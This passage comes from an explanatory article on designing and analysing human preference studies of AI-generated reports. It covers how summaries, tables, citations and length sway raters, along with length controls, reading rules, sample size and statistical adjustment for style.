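*LLM or Human?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from research abstracts, which are themselves summaries. Participants chose between abstracts written by people, written by a language model, or written by people and then edited by a model. They preferred the edited ones 45% of the time and each of the other two kinds 27–28% of the time. Some praised the clearer organisation, while others noted that polish couldn't make up for missing evidence. But the preference came mainly from the group that had information about authorship, and editing changes wording as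 well as structure. The study also compared ways of writing a summary and didn't test whether a report should have one.

Testing an executive summary is harder than testing a table, because adding a summary also adds words. A researcher can avoid this by changing where the summary appears. Half the raters would see a 150-word summary at the start of report B, under "Summary", and the other half would see the same words at the end, under "Conclusion". Both groups would compare B with the same report from A. If B won 60% of the votes with the summary first and 52% with it last, putting it first would have raised B's share by eight percentage points, with no change in content or length.

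The same experiment could check whether raters read the summary instead of the body. Suppose the 150-word summary recommends battery buses, and the body limits that recommendation to routes under 250 km. After voting, raters would say whether the recommendation applies to a 300 km route. If those who saw the summary first missed the limit more often, the summary probably discouraged them from reading further.

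### Telling useful structure from decoration

Voters on Compar:IA seem to reward formatting when it is useful for the request, rather than wherever they see it. Code blocks, which set computer code apart from the surrounding text, were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when people asked for code and 6.1% lower odds when they asked for a piece of writing. The estimated increase for headings was largest, at 16.9%, when people asked for a list or table. These figures are exploratory because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated.

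In a report, the difference may come down to whether a table lets the reader do something that the text doesn't. Suppose the text of a bus report already explains that battery buses are cheaper than hydrogen ones, that cold weather reduces their range, and that both types are quieter than diesel. This table adds nothing:

| Theme | Key insight |
|---|---|
| Cost | Battery buses are cheaper than hydrogen buses |
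| Winter | Cold weather reduces the range of battery buses |
| Noise | Both types are quieter than diesel buses |

This one, with invented figures, lets the transport office work out an answer for its own routes:

| Bus | Cost per km | Range in mild weather | Range at −15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | €1.10 | 600 km | 580 km |
| Battery | €0.82 | 300 km | 210 km |
| Hydrogen | €1.00 | 400 km | 370 km |

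A planner with a 240 km winter route and no chance to recharge on the way can use the second table to rule out the battery bus and see that hydrogen is the cheaper of the other two. Some of the second table's advantage comes from figures that the first one lacks. If those figures were already in the text, the table would still save the planner from collecting them.

Raters could separate the two kinds of table by answering a few questions in a fixed order:

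1. Which report is better overall?
2. According to each report, which is the cheapest bus for a 240 km route at −15 °C without recharging?
3. For each table, what is one comparison that it made easier? Write "none" if there isn't one.
4. Which report is better if you ignore how it looks?

The overall vote comes first so that the later questions don't draw attention to the tables. For the second question, the software would record the time and accuracy of each answer. Half the raters would start with report A and half with report B. The third question asks raters to name a comparison, which is a stricter test than asking whether a table was helpful, a question they may say yes to just to be polite. The fourth question is the least reliable because people may not know how much the layout influenced them.

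Some evidence from automatic judging suggests that specific questions help, but it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of choices by GPT-4. When GPT-4 simply picked the better answer, bold text appeared in 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones. When it first rated qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%. However, lists were about 24% more common in preferred answers in both sets. The two sets also contained different answers, so the questions may not explain the smaller gap for bold text.

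The answers are most informative in combination. If a rater prefers B, finds the right bus faster in B and names a comparison that its table made easier, the rater probably chose B because the table was useful. If the rater prefers B but finds the bus faster in A and writes "none" for every table in B, the rater may have chosen B because of how the tables looked, or for another reason.

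## How citations sway the choice

System B's 60 citations are useful to a reader who opens some of them. A planner who doubts that battery buses lose 30% of their range in severe cold can follow the link to the figure's source. If a reader opens none, the citations are just part of the report's appearance, like its tables, and a page full of them suggests a lot of research whether or not the sources support the text.

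*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people on whether citations affect trust. Each participant typed ten questions and rated from 1 to 10 how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The links were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions.

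Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations earned more trust than random ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants could see a link's web address by moving the mouse over its marker, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked random links this way, average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Seeing the addresses may have removed the extra trust, or people may have looked because they already doubted the answer.

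The comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, so its results are less certain than they look. It also measured trust in three-sentence answers, which is different from choosing one answer over another.

### Search Arena

The best-known evidence from actual votes comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They added a tab to the Chatbot Arena website where anyone could compare two anonymous AI systems that search the web, with no login required. Over seven weeks, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with systems from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and cast 12,652 votes. The answers had clickable citations, usually to between four and seven sources.

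The researchers added differences in length and citations to a Bradley-Terry model. The last column below converts their coefficients into chances of winning, in the same way as for SciArena. These percentages are again only a guide.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57.1% |
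| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | – |

For the last three rows, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of request and downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. It then labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

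Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The researchers conclude that voters may respond to the mere presence of citations. That is plausible, but some of the "irrelevant" citations were borderline. The examples the researchers examined included sources on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter could open such a page and still find it useful.

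Answer length could also produce this pattern. Suppose one answer has 10 citations, 7 of which support their claims, and another has 20, 14 of which do. The second has twice as many supporting citations and twice as many irrelevant ones. If voters prefer it because it covers more, both kinds of citation will appear to help equally, even if nobody looked at them. Miroyan and colleagues describe no adjustment for length in this analysis, and they call all their results on preferences correlational. Still, if many voters had opened the links and marked answers down for irrelevant citations, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

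Voters did seem to respond, at least indirectly, to the kind of source. With the number of citations held equal, answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date. In one example, a voter comparing two answers about sports news preferred the one that cited a news outlet's sports pages to the one that cited Wikipedia.

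*OmniScientist* (2025) makes the stronger claim that literature reviews with more citations "consistently" did better in votes, even when they discussed each source only briefly. Reviews that cited fewer works but interpreted them in more depth often lost. The votes came from ScienceArena (a different site from SciArena), where PhD students and academics compare anonymous answers.

The evidence that citation markers sway voters is weak. The paper's section on citations describes single cases, with screenshots, but gives no vote counts, coefficients or statistical tests. In one case the losing review had five citations, which the paper calls far too few for a literature review. A voter could have rejected that review because it missed most of the field, even if the other review's citation markers did not impress them.

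### Counting markers and counting sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) looked at citations in more detail in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and got a different result. They re-analysed 12,249 votes from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions based on survey articles. SciArena's raters were researchers, ResearchQA's had PhD-level training, and both groups could consult the cited sources. The analysis used mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between groups of votes, such as those on different subjects.

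They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of different sources and $p_i$ is the share of the citations that go to source $i$. Suppose two short reports on buses, "Even" and "Uneven", use the same four sources:

| Source | Citations in Even | Citations in Uneven |
|---|---|---|
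| City bus trial | 1 | 5 |
| Hydrogen cost study | 1 | 1 |
| Winter range test | 1 | 1 |
| Depot survey | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

Each source in Even has a quarter of the citations. In Uneven, the bus trial has five eighths and each of the others one eighth:

$$H_{\text{Even}} = -4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 2$$

$$H_{\text{Uneven}} = -\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55$$

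Uneven has twice as many citations but less diversity, because it relies mostly on one source. The measure doesn't account for whether the sources are independent, so four press releases from the same bus manufacturer would also score 2 if the report cited each once.

The table shows how much the chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over its opponent on one feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

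| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

A mismatch is a citation marker with no entry in the reference list, or an entry with no marker. The raters seem to have penalised mismatches heavily. They could have done so without opening any sources, since a marker [9] looks wrong when the list stops at 8. A mismatch is a defect, but it reflects how carefully a system assembled its references more than whether they support the text.

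The ResearchQA figures call for extra caution because all 169 comparisons were between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis of human votes did not control for which system wrote each answer. If one system made more mismatches and also gave worse explanations, some of the 10.1 points could be due to the explanations. The same problem affects the large figures for diversity and length.

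### Why more citations help in one study and hurt in another

Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so the −3.5 mostly reflects the effect of citing more often without drawing on a wider range of sources. Adding a new source usually raises both diversity and the number of citations, so the negative figures don't show that readers want fewer sources.

Suppose readers give a report three points for each source and take one away for each marker, because markers interrupt the text. Even gets 12 − 4 = 8 points and Uneven gets 12 − 8 = 4. A third report, "Wide", cites eight different sources once each and gets 24 − 8 = 16. Uneven and Wide both have eight markers, but Uneven scores lower than Even and Wide scores higher. If most reports with many markers resemble Wide, markers will seem to help unless the analysis also accounts for the diversity of sources. With diversity included, the analysis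 will show that markers hurt and new sources help.

This could explain why Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations on SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect on the same site. Both analyses used votes from SciArena's researchers, so the raters can't explain much of the difference. But Hou and colleagues left out ties and any comparison in which an answer had no citations. Their analysis therefore can't show the effect of going from no citations to a few, which may matter more to a reader than going from ten to fifteen.

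Search Arena's voters also differ from SciArena's. They could click on the links, but a casual visitor has less reason than a researcher to open a paper and may not be able to judge it. Search Arena's systems also do their own searches instead of sharing one set of passages, as SciArena's do, so a longer citation list may show that a system found more. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it used a large search setting and 57.6% when it used a medium one. The large setting also produced longer answers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better searching.

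The effect of citations also depends on what the user asked for. On Search Arena, the number of citations had the largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help with fixing a fault. Someone trying to restart a ticket machine can test the instructions by following them.

### Why length seemed not to matter on SciArena

The SciArena figure for length, −1.2 points, is not statistically significant. Hou and colleagues held unique content constant, using software to estimate how much of one answer has no counterpart in the other. The length figure therefore reflects the effect of extra words that add little new material, so it need not contradict the studies in which people preferred longer texts. If B is longer because it covers six cities and A covers two, much of B's advantage will show up under unique content.

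Some length bias could end up there too, because the software can't measure whether new material is useful. If only one report has a general paragraph on the history of buses, that paragraph counts as unique content, and a reader who is impressed by it will seem to be rewarding content rather than length. Goldberg and colleagues' padded conference reviews are better evidence because the researchers knew that the added text was useless.

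The result also depends on the data. With the same kind of measure in ResearchQA, length had a strong positive effect and unique content had none. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, the set-up and the answers may explain this. So the SciArena result is evidence that the researchers who judged those answers didn't reward extra words as such, but it doesn't show that lawyers, or a transport office comparing two long reports, would judge the same way.

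### Hiding citations, showing them in one style, or scoring them separately

If the transport office is choosing a subscription, it should see the citations as each system delivers them. For other questions, a researcher can change what raters see, but each way of doing this has a drawback.

Hiding the markers and reference lists stops a large number of citations from making a report seem authoritative, but it also makes a claim from a good study look the same as one that the system invented. Hiding them suits a test of how well the reports explain something, but it is a poor way to find out which system does better research. A researcher can learn more by showing citations to some raters and hiding them from others, as Feng and colleagues did with physicians.

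Showing all citations in one style helps hide which system wrote the report, but probably does little to reduce the effect of how many there are, because sixty markers look like a lot in any style. Miroyan and colleagues randomly displayed answers in either a standard citation style or the system's own, and found that the choice of style had no significant effect on votes or rankings. One option is to replace every marker with the same small symbol, which opens the source when clicked, and to leave out the list of sources at the end. Raters can then check any claim without seeing a total, although they will still notice how dense the symbols are.

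Raters may react strongly to mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, so converting a report to the normalised format must not create or repair any. A program should count the mismatches before and after conversion. Leaving out the reference list hides them, so the researcher would have to report them separately.

The best way to find out whether the sources support the text is to score them as a separate question, provided someone checks them. Asking for a general impression isn't enough. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated source quality even when they couldn't see any citations. Hou and colleagues recommend clear criteria for judging citations, or tools that show raters the relevant passage.

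A simple procedure would be to pick five factual claims at random from each report and have a checker mark whether the cited source supports each one fully, partly or not at all. Because the number of claims is the same for each report, B gets no credit just for having 60 citations. The sample should include claims without a citation, because otherwise a system could score well by citing only what is easy to support. At two minutes per claim, this takes 20 minutes for each pair of reports. The checkers should not be the people who vote on the reports, since checking sources would change how they vote.

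Five claims are too few to judge a single report, but 40 questions would give each system 200 checked claims. If the sources fully supported 190 of A's claims and 160 of B's, A would lead by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 (somewhat more if errors cluster in a few reports). If B still won 60% of the overall votes, readers may have had good reasons to prefer it, such as clearer advice, but better sourcing wouldn't be one of them.

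An experiment could test more directly whether raters check citations. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four automatic judges, altering an answer's reference list but not its text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Swapping web addresses between sources reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, which is unsurprising because the judges couldn't open the links.

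A researcher could test whether raters' choices depend on where citations lead by showing half of them report B with its own links and the other half the same report with a third of the links swapped for wrong ones, then telling everyone about the change afterwards. The two versions would look identical until someone clicked a link. If B won 60% of the votes with the correct links and 59% with the swapped ones, and the software recorded hardly any clicks, any effect of B's citations on the vote would have come mainly from their appearance. If raters did click and B's share still didn't fall, they may have missed the errors or decided that the rest of the report mattered more.

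## Designing the study: word limits, reading rules, versions and sample size

Researchers can deal with some of these problems before anyone votes by having both systems write to the same length and asking raters to read each report to the end. These choices also affect whether the study measures which report people prefer as delivered, which has the better content when presentation is equal, or which system people prefer at equal length.

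### Five ways to control length

| Control | What it equalises | How it can fail | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same maximum length | The most that each system can write | One system stops far below the limit, or moves material into notes that don't count | Winner at equal length, if both write close to the limit |
| A target length in the prompt | Approximate length | A system misses the target, or pads its report to reach it | Winner at that length |
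| Pairs of similar length | Length, without changing the reports | The remaining questions are unusual | Winner at equal length, on those questions only |
| Matching sections | Topic, and often length | One report has no such section | Better content, on one topic |
| Extracted claims | Layout and order | A longer report has more claims that might score | Better content, leaving aside organisation |

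A maximum word count works best with a minimum, for example 1,400 to 1,600 words. The prompt should state whether tables, notes and references count, because a system could otherwise move many of its findings into an appendix. If a report falls outside the range, the researcher can run the system again and use the first report that fits, because picking the best of several attempts would favour whichever system needed more attempts.

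*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems responded to length limits when writing reports from a collection of news articles. TREC is a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each of the 61 requests came with two limits, 2,000 and 10,000 characters, or roughly 330 and 1,700 words. The organisers cut off any text beyond the limit before scoring. They write that most entries went over, but in their table only four of the 13 teams averaged more than 2,000 characters under the short limit, and only two averaged more than 10,000 under the long one.

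Four teams wrote almost the same amount under both limits. One of them averaged about 10,700 characters each time, so the short limit removed more than four-fifths of its text. The organisers' system averaged 1,319 characters under both limits. It scored 0.562 both times on an automatic measure that combined coverage of the required facts with support from the cited sources. This ranked second under the short limit but 29th under the long one, because other systems used the extra space to cover more. Another team's system rose from joint 17th under the short limit to first under the long one.

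Across all entries, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60, so about 80% of pairs of entries were in the same order under both limits. Lawrie and colleagues warn that some of the reshuffling could be noise, since the automatic scorer agreed with human assessors only about as well (0.62) when both scored the same short reports. The organisers' system is a clearer case, because its own score didn't change. Human assessors scored only the short reports, because scoring the long ones would have cost too much.

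Mayfield and colleagues point out that a length limit also discourages systems from exploiting the scoring by adding sentences that have only a small chance of matching something an assessor wants.

### Why cutting off a report is unfair

TREC's teams knew the limits in advance, so a report that ran over had failed to follow an instruction. It would be much less fair to cut B's 4,000-word bus report at 1,500 words only because A's is that long. B may discuss costs first, then winter range, and give its recommendation on the last page. The cut would remove the recommendation, and raters would blame B for an omission the researcher caused.

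The cut would also favour reports that open with their conclusions. Doing so helps a busy reader, but a report planned at 4,000 words need not put everything important in the first 1,500. The researcher should ask B for a new report within the limit. If that isn't possible, a summary of the whole report is better than its first 1,500 words, though it will reflect the summariser's choices as well as B's.

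### Selecting pairs, sections or claims

Choosing only pairs of similar length leaves the reports as they are, but those pairs may be unrepresentative. Suppose A usually writes 1,500 words and B usually writes 4,000, and only eight of 100 questions produce reports within 20% of each other in length. On those eight, B may have found unusually little or A unusually much, so the result would be weak evidence about the other 92. Matching pairs after the votes are in has the same weakness.

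Comparing matching sections avoids some of this. Raters could read only what each report says about winter range, and the researcher could repeat this for costs and depots. The researcher has to choose the topics before seeing the reports, since it would otherwise be easy to pick the ones that B covers best. Raters who read only one section also can't judge whether it fits the rest of the report.

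Extracting claims goes further. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier task that limited reports to 2,000 characters. Assessors listed about 14 questions that each report should answer, then recorded which ones each sentence answered. They did not know whether a sentence had a citation, so a citation marker couldn't make an answer look more convincing.

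Depending on the language of the sources, the average report contained between 0.6 and 1.9 crucial, properly supported facts that were missing from the assessors' list. The scores also don't measure how well the sentences work together. A report could state the cost of battery buses and the length of the city's routes without explaining what the two facts mean for the decision.

### Reading rules in a large study of deep-research reports

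*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* includes the full instructions for its 16 annotators. All of them had at least a master's degree. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. They then followed the same steps for every pair:

1. Read the question and note what it asks for.
2. Read Report 1 in full and then Report 2 in full, without comparing them yet.
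3. Read the reports again side by side and compare four qualities.
4. Choose one report and write one to three sentences giving the main reason.

The four qualities were alignment (whether the report answers the question), usefulness, completeness and coherence. If different reports were better on different qualities, annotators used that order of priority, so a report that answered the question would beat a better-organised one that didn't.

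The software removed the systems' names and randomised the order of the reports but kept their formatting and citations. It did not allow ties. The researchers expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that took less than three minutes. Annotators could judge at most 30 pairs a day. One pair in 20 had a known answer, and annotators who got too many of these wrong had to stop and retrain.

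Three annotators judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on law (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). The researchers kept only the two strongest reports for each question, so many of the choices must have been close. This makes it hard to tell how much the reading rules helped.

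The expected 15 minutes may also be too short for annotators to follow the rules. At 238 words a minute, they can read about 3,600 words in that time, which is enough to read two 1,800-word reports once but leaves no time for the second, side-by-side reading. A study of longer reports needs to allow, and pay for, more time. The three-minute check would also miss an annotator who skimmed for four minutes.

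### Do warnings against bias work?

All 16 annotators received the study's warnings about length, formatting and citation counts, so the results can't show what effect the warnings had. The agreement figures don't show whether the warnings worked either, because a shared bias also produces agreement. Direct tests of such warnings on human raters are hard to find.

The written reasons might reveal the influence of formatting if an annotator admits to liking a neat table. They are less useful for detecting the effect of length, since someone impressed by 4,000 words will probably write that the report was "more complete".

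Researchers could give the warnings to a random half of the raters. Suppose a report that explains everything twice beats the original 60% of the time without a warning and 52% with one. The warning seems to have worked, but it may also have made raters suspicious of all long reports. To check, the researchers need a second comparison, between the original and a longer version with new findings. If that version wins 72% of the time without the warning and 71% with it, raters have learned to discount repetition. If it wins only 62% with the warning, they are marking down useful material as well.

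### Votes on passages

Raters can also judge parts of a report. On *Deep Research Comparator*, 17 students and industry researchers chose the better of two reports and could also highlight any passage and vote it up or down. They cast 593 votes on passages while comparing three systems on 176 questions.

| System | Passages voted up | Passages voted down | Share voted up | Rank in overall votes |
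|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 255 | 33 | 89% | 1 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 161 | 17 | 90% | 2 |
| Simple DeepResearch | 101 | 27 | 79% | 3 |

(The paper's own table appears to have swapped the headings for passages and for the steps of each system's search. The version here follows the totals and percentages given elsewhere in the paper.)

The system with the lowest share of approved passages also came last overall. The other two systems' shares were too close to tell apart. Raters chose which passages to highlight, and 87% of their votes were positive, so the votes mostly show what they liked enough to highlight. Longer reports also give raters more to highlight.

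Having the software pick five passages of equal length at random from each report would be more informative. Suppose raters find 70% of the passages from A's 1,500-word report useful, and 50% of those from B's 4,000-word report. A's report is more efficient to read, but B's contains about 2,000 useful words, compared with 1,050 in A's. If B also wins the overall vote, its readers may want the extra material. A different group should judge the passages, because raters who have just voted for B may defend their choice.

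### Showing native and normalised versions

Word limits and reading rules leave open how much of B's lead comes from its layout. To measure this, a researcher can show some raters the native versions of both reports and others the normalised versions. Chance decides which version each rater sees, so the two groups should be similar in every other way. The presentation effect is the difference between the win rates:

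$$\text{presentation effect} = W_{\text{native}} - W_{\text{normalised}}$$

If B wins 65% of the native comparisons and 55% of the normalised ones, the presentation effect is 10 percentage points in B's favour. The same study therefore shows both which report people prefer as delivered and which they prefer when presentation is equal.

The software should make the random choice separately for each question, so that both versions cover the same questions. A rater can see native reports for some questions and normalised ones for others, but never both versions of the same question. This balances differences between raters. If seeing B's tables on one question might make its plain version look poor on the next, each rater can see only one version throughout, but the study will then need more raters.

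The 10 points combine the effects of both layouts. To separate them, the researcher can also pair a native report with a normalised one. These invented figures show B's win rate in each case:

| | A native | A normalised |
|---|---|---|
| **B native** | 65% | 70% |
| **B normalised** | 50% | 55% |

B's layout raises its win rate by 15 points, whichever version of A it faces, and A's layout lowers it by five, so the net effect is 10 points. The mixed pairs may look odd because one report has its own tables and headings and the other is plain, so they work better as an addition to the main design than as a replacement.

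This design would have shown Hwang and colleagues how much converting the reports to one format contributed to a gap in their results. Experts ranked Elicit fifth of six systems, while the automatic scores ranked it second. The difference in win rates would still include the effect of any findings lost in the conversion, so someone has to check first that the content is intact.

### How many judgements are enough

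A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose B's true win rate is 55%. In a study with 100 votes, B will lose or draw almost one time in five just by chance. Researchers therefore usually choose a sample large enough to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent votes needed to distinguish a win rate $p$ from 50% is approximately:

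$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives 783 votes for a true win rate of 55% and 194 for 60%. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula assumes no ties. If 20% of votes are ties and the researcher excludes them, the number needed rises from 783 to 979.

It also assumes that every vote is independent, as if a different person cast each one. In practice, raters judge several pairs, and someone who likes B's style on one question will probably like it on the next. The design effect shows how many times more votes the study needs as a result:

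$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per rater and $r$ is the correlation between votes by the same rater. An $r$ of 0.05 means that raters' individual preferences for B typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. The table shows the total number of votes needed when $r$ is 0.05.

| True win rate | Independent votes | 10 pairs per rater | 30 pairs per rater |
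|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,136 | 1,919 |
| 60% | 194 | 282 | 476 |
| 65% | 85 | 124 | 209 |

To detect a win rate of 55%, a researcher could recruit 114 people to judge 10 pairs each or 64 people to judge 30 each. If each pair takes 22 minutes to read, as with the bus reports, the first option requires about 420 hours of reading and the second about 700.

Giving the same few people more pairs to judge eventually stops helping, because $k$ raters can't provide more information than $k/r$ independent votes. With an $r$ of 0.05, five experts are worth at most 100 independent votes, and it takes at least 40 raters to reach 783. This limit matters if the study is meant to describe people like the raters, but not if the transport office only wants to know what its own five planners prefer, since all five are already voting.

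Votes on the same question are also correlated. If annotators agree as much as those in the 5,651-pair study did, we can use its kappa of 0.428 as a rough value for $r$. Three votes on one pair then count as only about 1.6 independent votes. At three votes per pair, it would take 1,454 votes on 485 pairs to match 783 votes on 783 different pairs. Annotators' reading time usually costs more than generating reports, so it makes sense to use more questions and collect one vote on most of them. A smaller set of pairs with two or three votes each is enough to measure agreement.

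Measuring the presentation effect requires a larger sample because it is a difference between two win rates, and both are uncertain. To detect a drop from 65% to 55%, a study needs about 376 independent votes on each version. For a drop from 60% to 55%, it needs about 1,534 on each, or more than 3,000 in total.

Most human evaluations are much smaller than this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from language-processing conferences that used people to evaluate long-form text. Among those that gave the figures, the median study had 170 items and three annotators. Even with 170 independent votes, a study could reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. Three raters with an $r$ of 0.05 could never be worth more than 60 independent votes, which raises the minimum detectable win rate to about 68%.

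Some recent studies of deep-research reports used very small samples. In a pilot for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two blinded raters judged 20 pairs and agreed on 13 (65%), but the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Wu and colleagues used 80 pairs to check their automatic judge against human preferences. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs, which avoids treating several comparisons on the same question as independent.

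A ranking can be reliable even when judges often disagree on individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) re-analysed MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. The two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, yet the experts as a group ranked the six models in the same order as the crowd workers. Disagreements can cancel out over thousands of votes, especially if some models are clearly better than others. They matter more when systems are close in quality. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing a strong system with a weak one, but only 55.3% when comparing the best two.

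### What to fix in advance and report

Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full and checked each against a list of 20 details that a reader would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer, and none reported all 20. The qualities that people judged were named in 98% of the papers, and 85% gave the number of items evaluated. Only about half included the instructions to annotators, 22% described a procedure for ensuring quality, and 9% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

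The true picture is probably worse, because the reviewers gave credit for any information on an item, even if it was too vague to be useful. They argue that most of this information fits in one paragraph, and offer a description of their own review as a model. That description gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%. Short summaries are useful, but readers also need the underlying data.

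The 20 items are meant for all kinds of long-form text, so they don't cover text length, on-screen order or the blinding of raters. A comparison of AI reports needs to cover these too. The table combines the most relevant of Mei and colleagues' items with controls specific to long reports.

| Part of the study | Fix before the first vote | Report with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Prompts, length range, rule for repeated attempts | Length of each system's reports, number of failed attempts |
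| Versions | Conversion rules, random assignment | Win rate for each version, errors found in conversion |
| Raters | Qualifications, number of raters, pairs per rater | Recruitment, pay, expertise, systems they already use |
| Reading | Instructions, warnings, shortest acceptable time | The full instructions, actual reading times |
| Votes | Treatment of ties, rules for excluding raters | Number of ties and exclusions, agreement |
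| Sample size | Smallest difference that matters, votes needed to detect it | Uncertainty that allows for repeated raters and questions |

The researcher also has to decide in advance what to use the overall vote to show. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems, but not for judging a single report or a single quality such as coverage. In one part of their study, four experts each compared reports on five questions close to their own field. An automatic measure of coverage matched the experts' overall choices only 25.0% of the time, but matched their separate ratings of coverage 58.3% of the time. The samples were small, but the gap suggests that the experts' overall choices depended heavily on things other than coverage.

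The experts also valued different things. One expert's overall choices most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether the sources supported the claims. If the transport office wants to know whether B covers more than A, it should ask raters that as well as which report they prefer.

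## Adjusting for length and formatting in the statistics

A word limit only helps if the researcher sets it before the systems write their reports. Often people have already voted, or the study has to use native reports, and B's reports are usually longer than A's. The researcher can still use those votes to estimate how B would do if the reports were more alike in length and formatting.

### Splitting the votes by length

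Suppose raters compare A and B on 200 questions. B wins 60% of the comparisons, but it has the longer report in 80% of them:

| | Comparisons | B's wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's report is longer | 160 | 104 | 65% |
| B's report is shorter | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Stratification means calculating the win rate in each group and averaging the rates with weights the researcher chooses. Weighting the groups by size reproduces the original 60%. Weighting them equally gives (65 + 40) / 2 = 52.5%, which estimates how often B would win if it had the longer report half the time. Most of B's lead seems to be associated with length.

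The adjusted win rate is less precise because 40 comparisons now count for as much as the other 160. The 95% interval is roughly 53% to 67% for the raw rate and 44% to 61% for the adjusted one. B is clearly ahead before the adjustment but could be ahead or behind after it.

Equal weighting would change one result in Feng and colleagues' clinical study. GPT-5.5 came last on accuracy, 19 points behind Gemini, but it rarely had the longer answer. Averaging its scores for when its answer was longer (+2.1) and when it was shorter (−23.2) gives about −10.6, almost level with Gemini's −9.7. This estimate is rough because the +2.1 comes from only a few comparisons.

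Stratifying by several features quickly leaves too few votes in each group. Sorting the votes by which report has more words, which has more headings, which has more bold text and which has more lists makes 16 groups. With 200 votes, that leaves an average of about 12 per group, and some groups would probably be empty.

### Style terms in the Bradley-Terry model

Style control handles several features at once by adding them to the Bradley-Terry model:

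$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(\beta_B - \beta_A + \gamma \cdot z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta_B$ and $\beta_A$ are the systems' log-strengths, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. $z$ lists the differences between the two reports, one for each feature, and $\gamma$ lists their coefficients. The dot multiplies each difference by its coefficient and adds up the results. If the reports are alike on every feature, $z$ is zero and the probability depends only on the systems' strengths.

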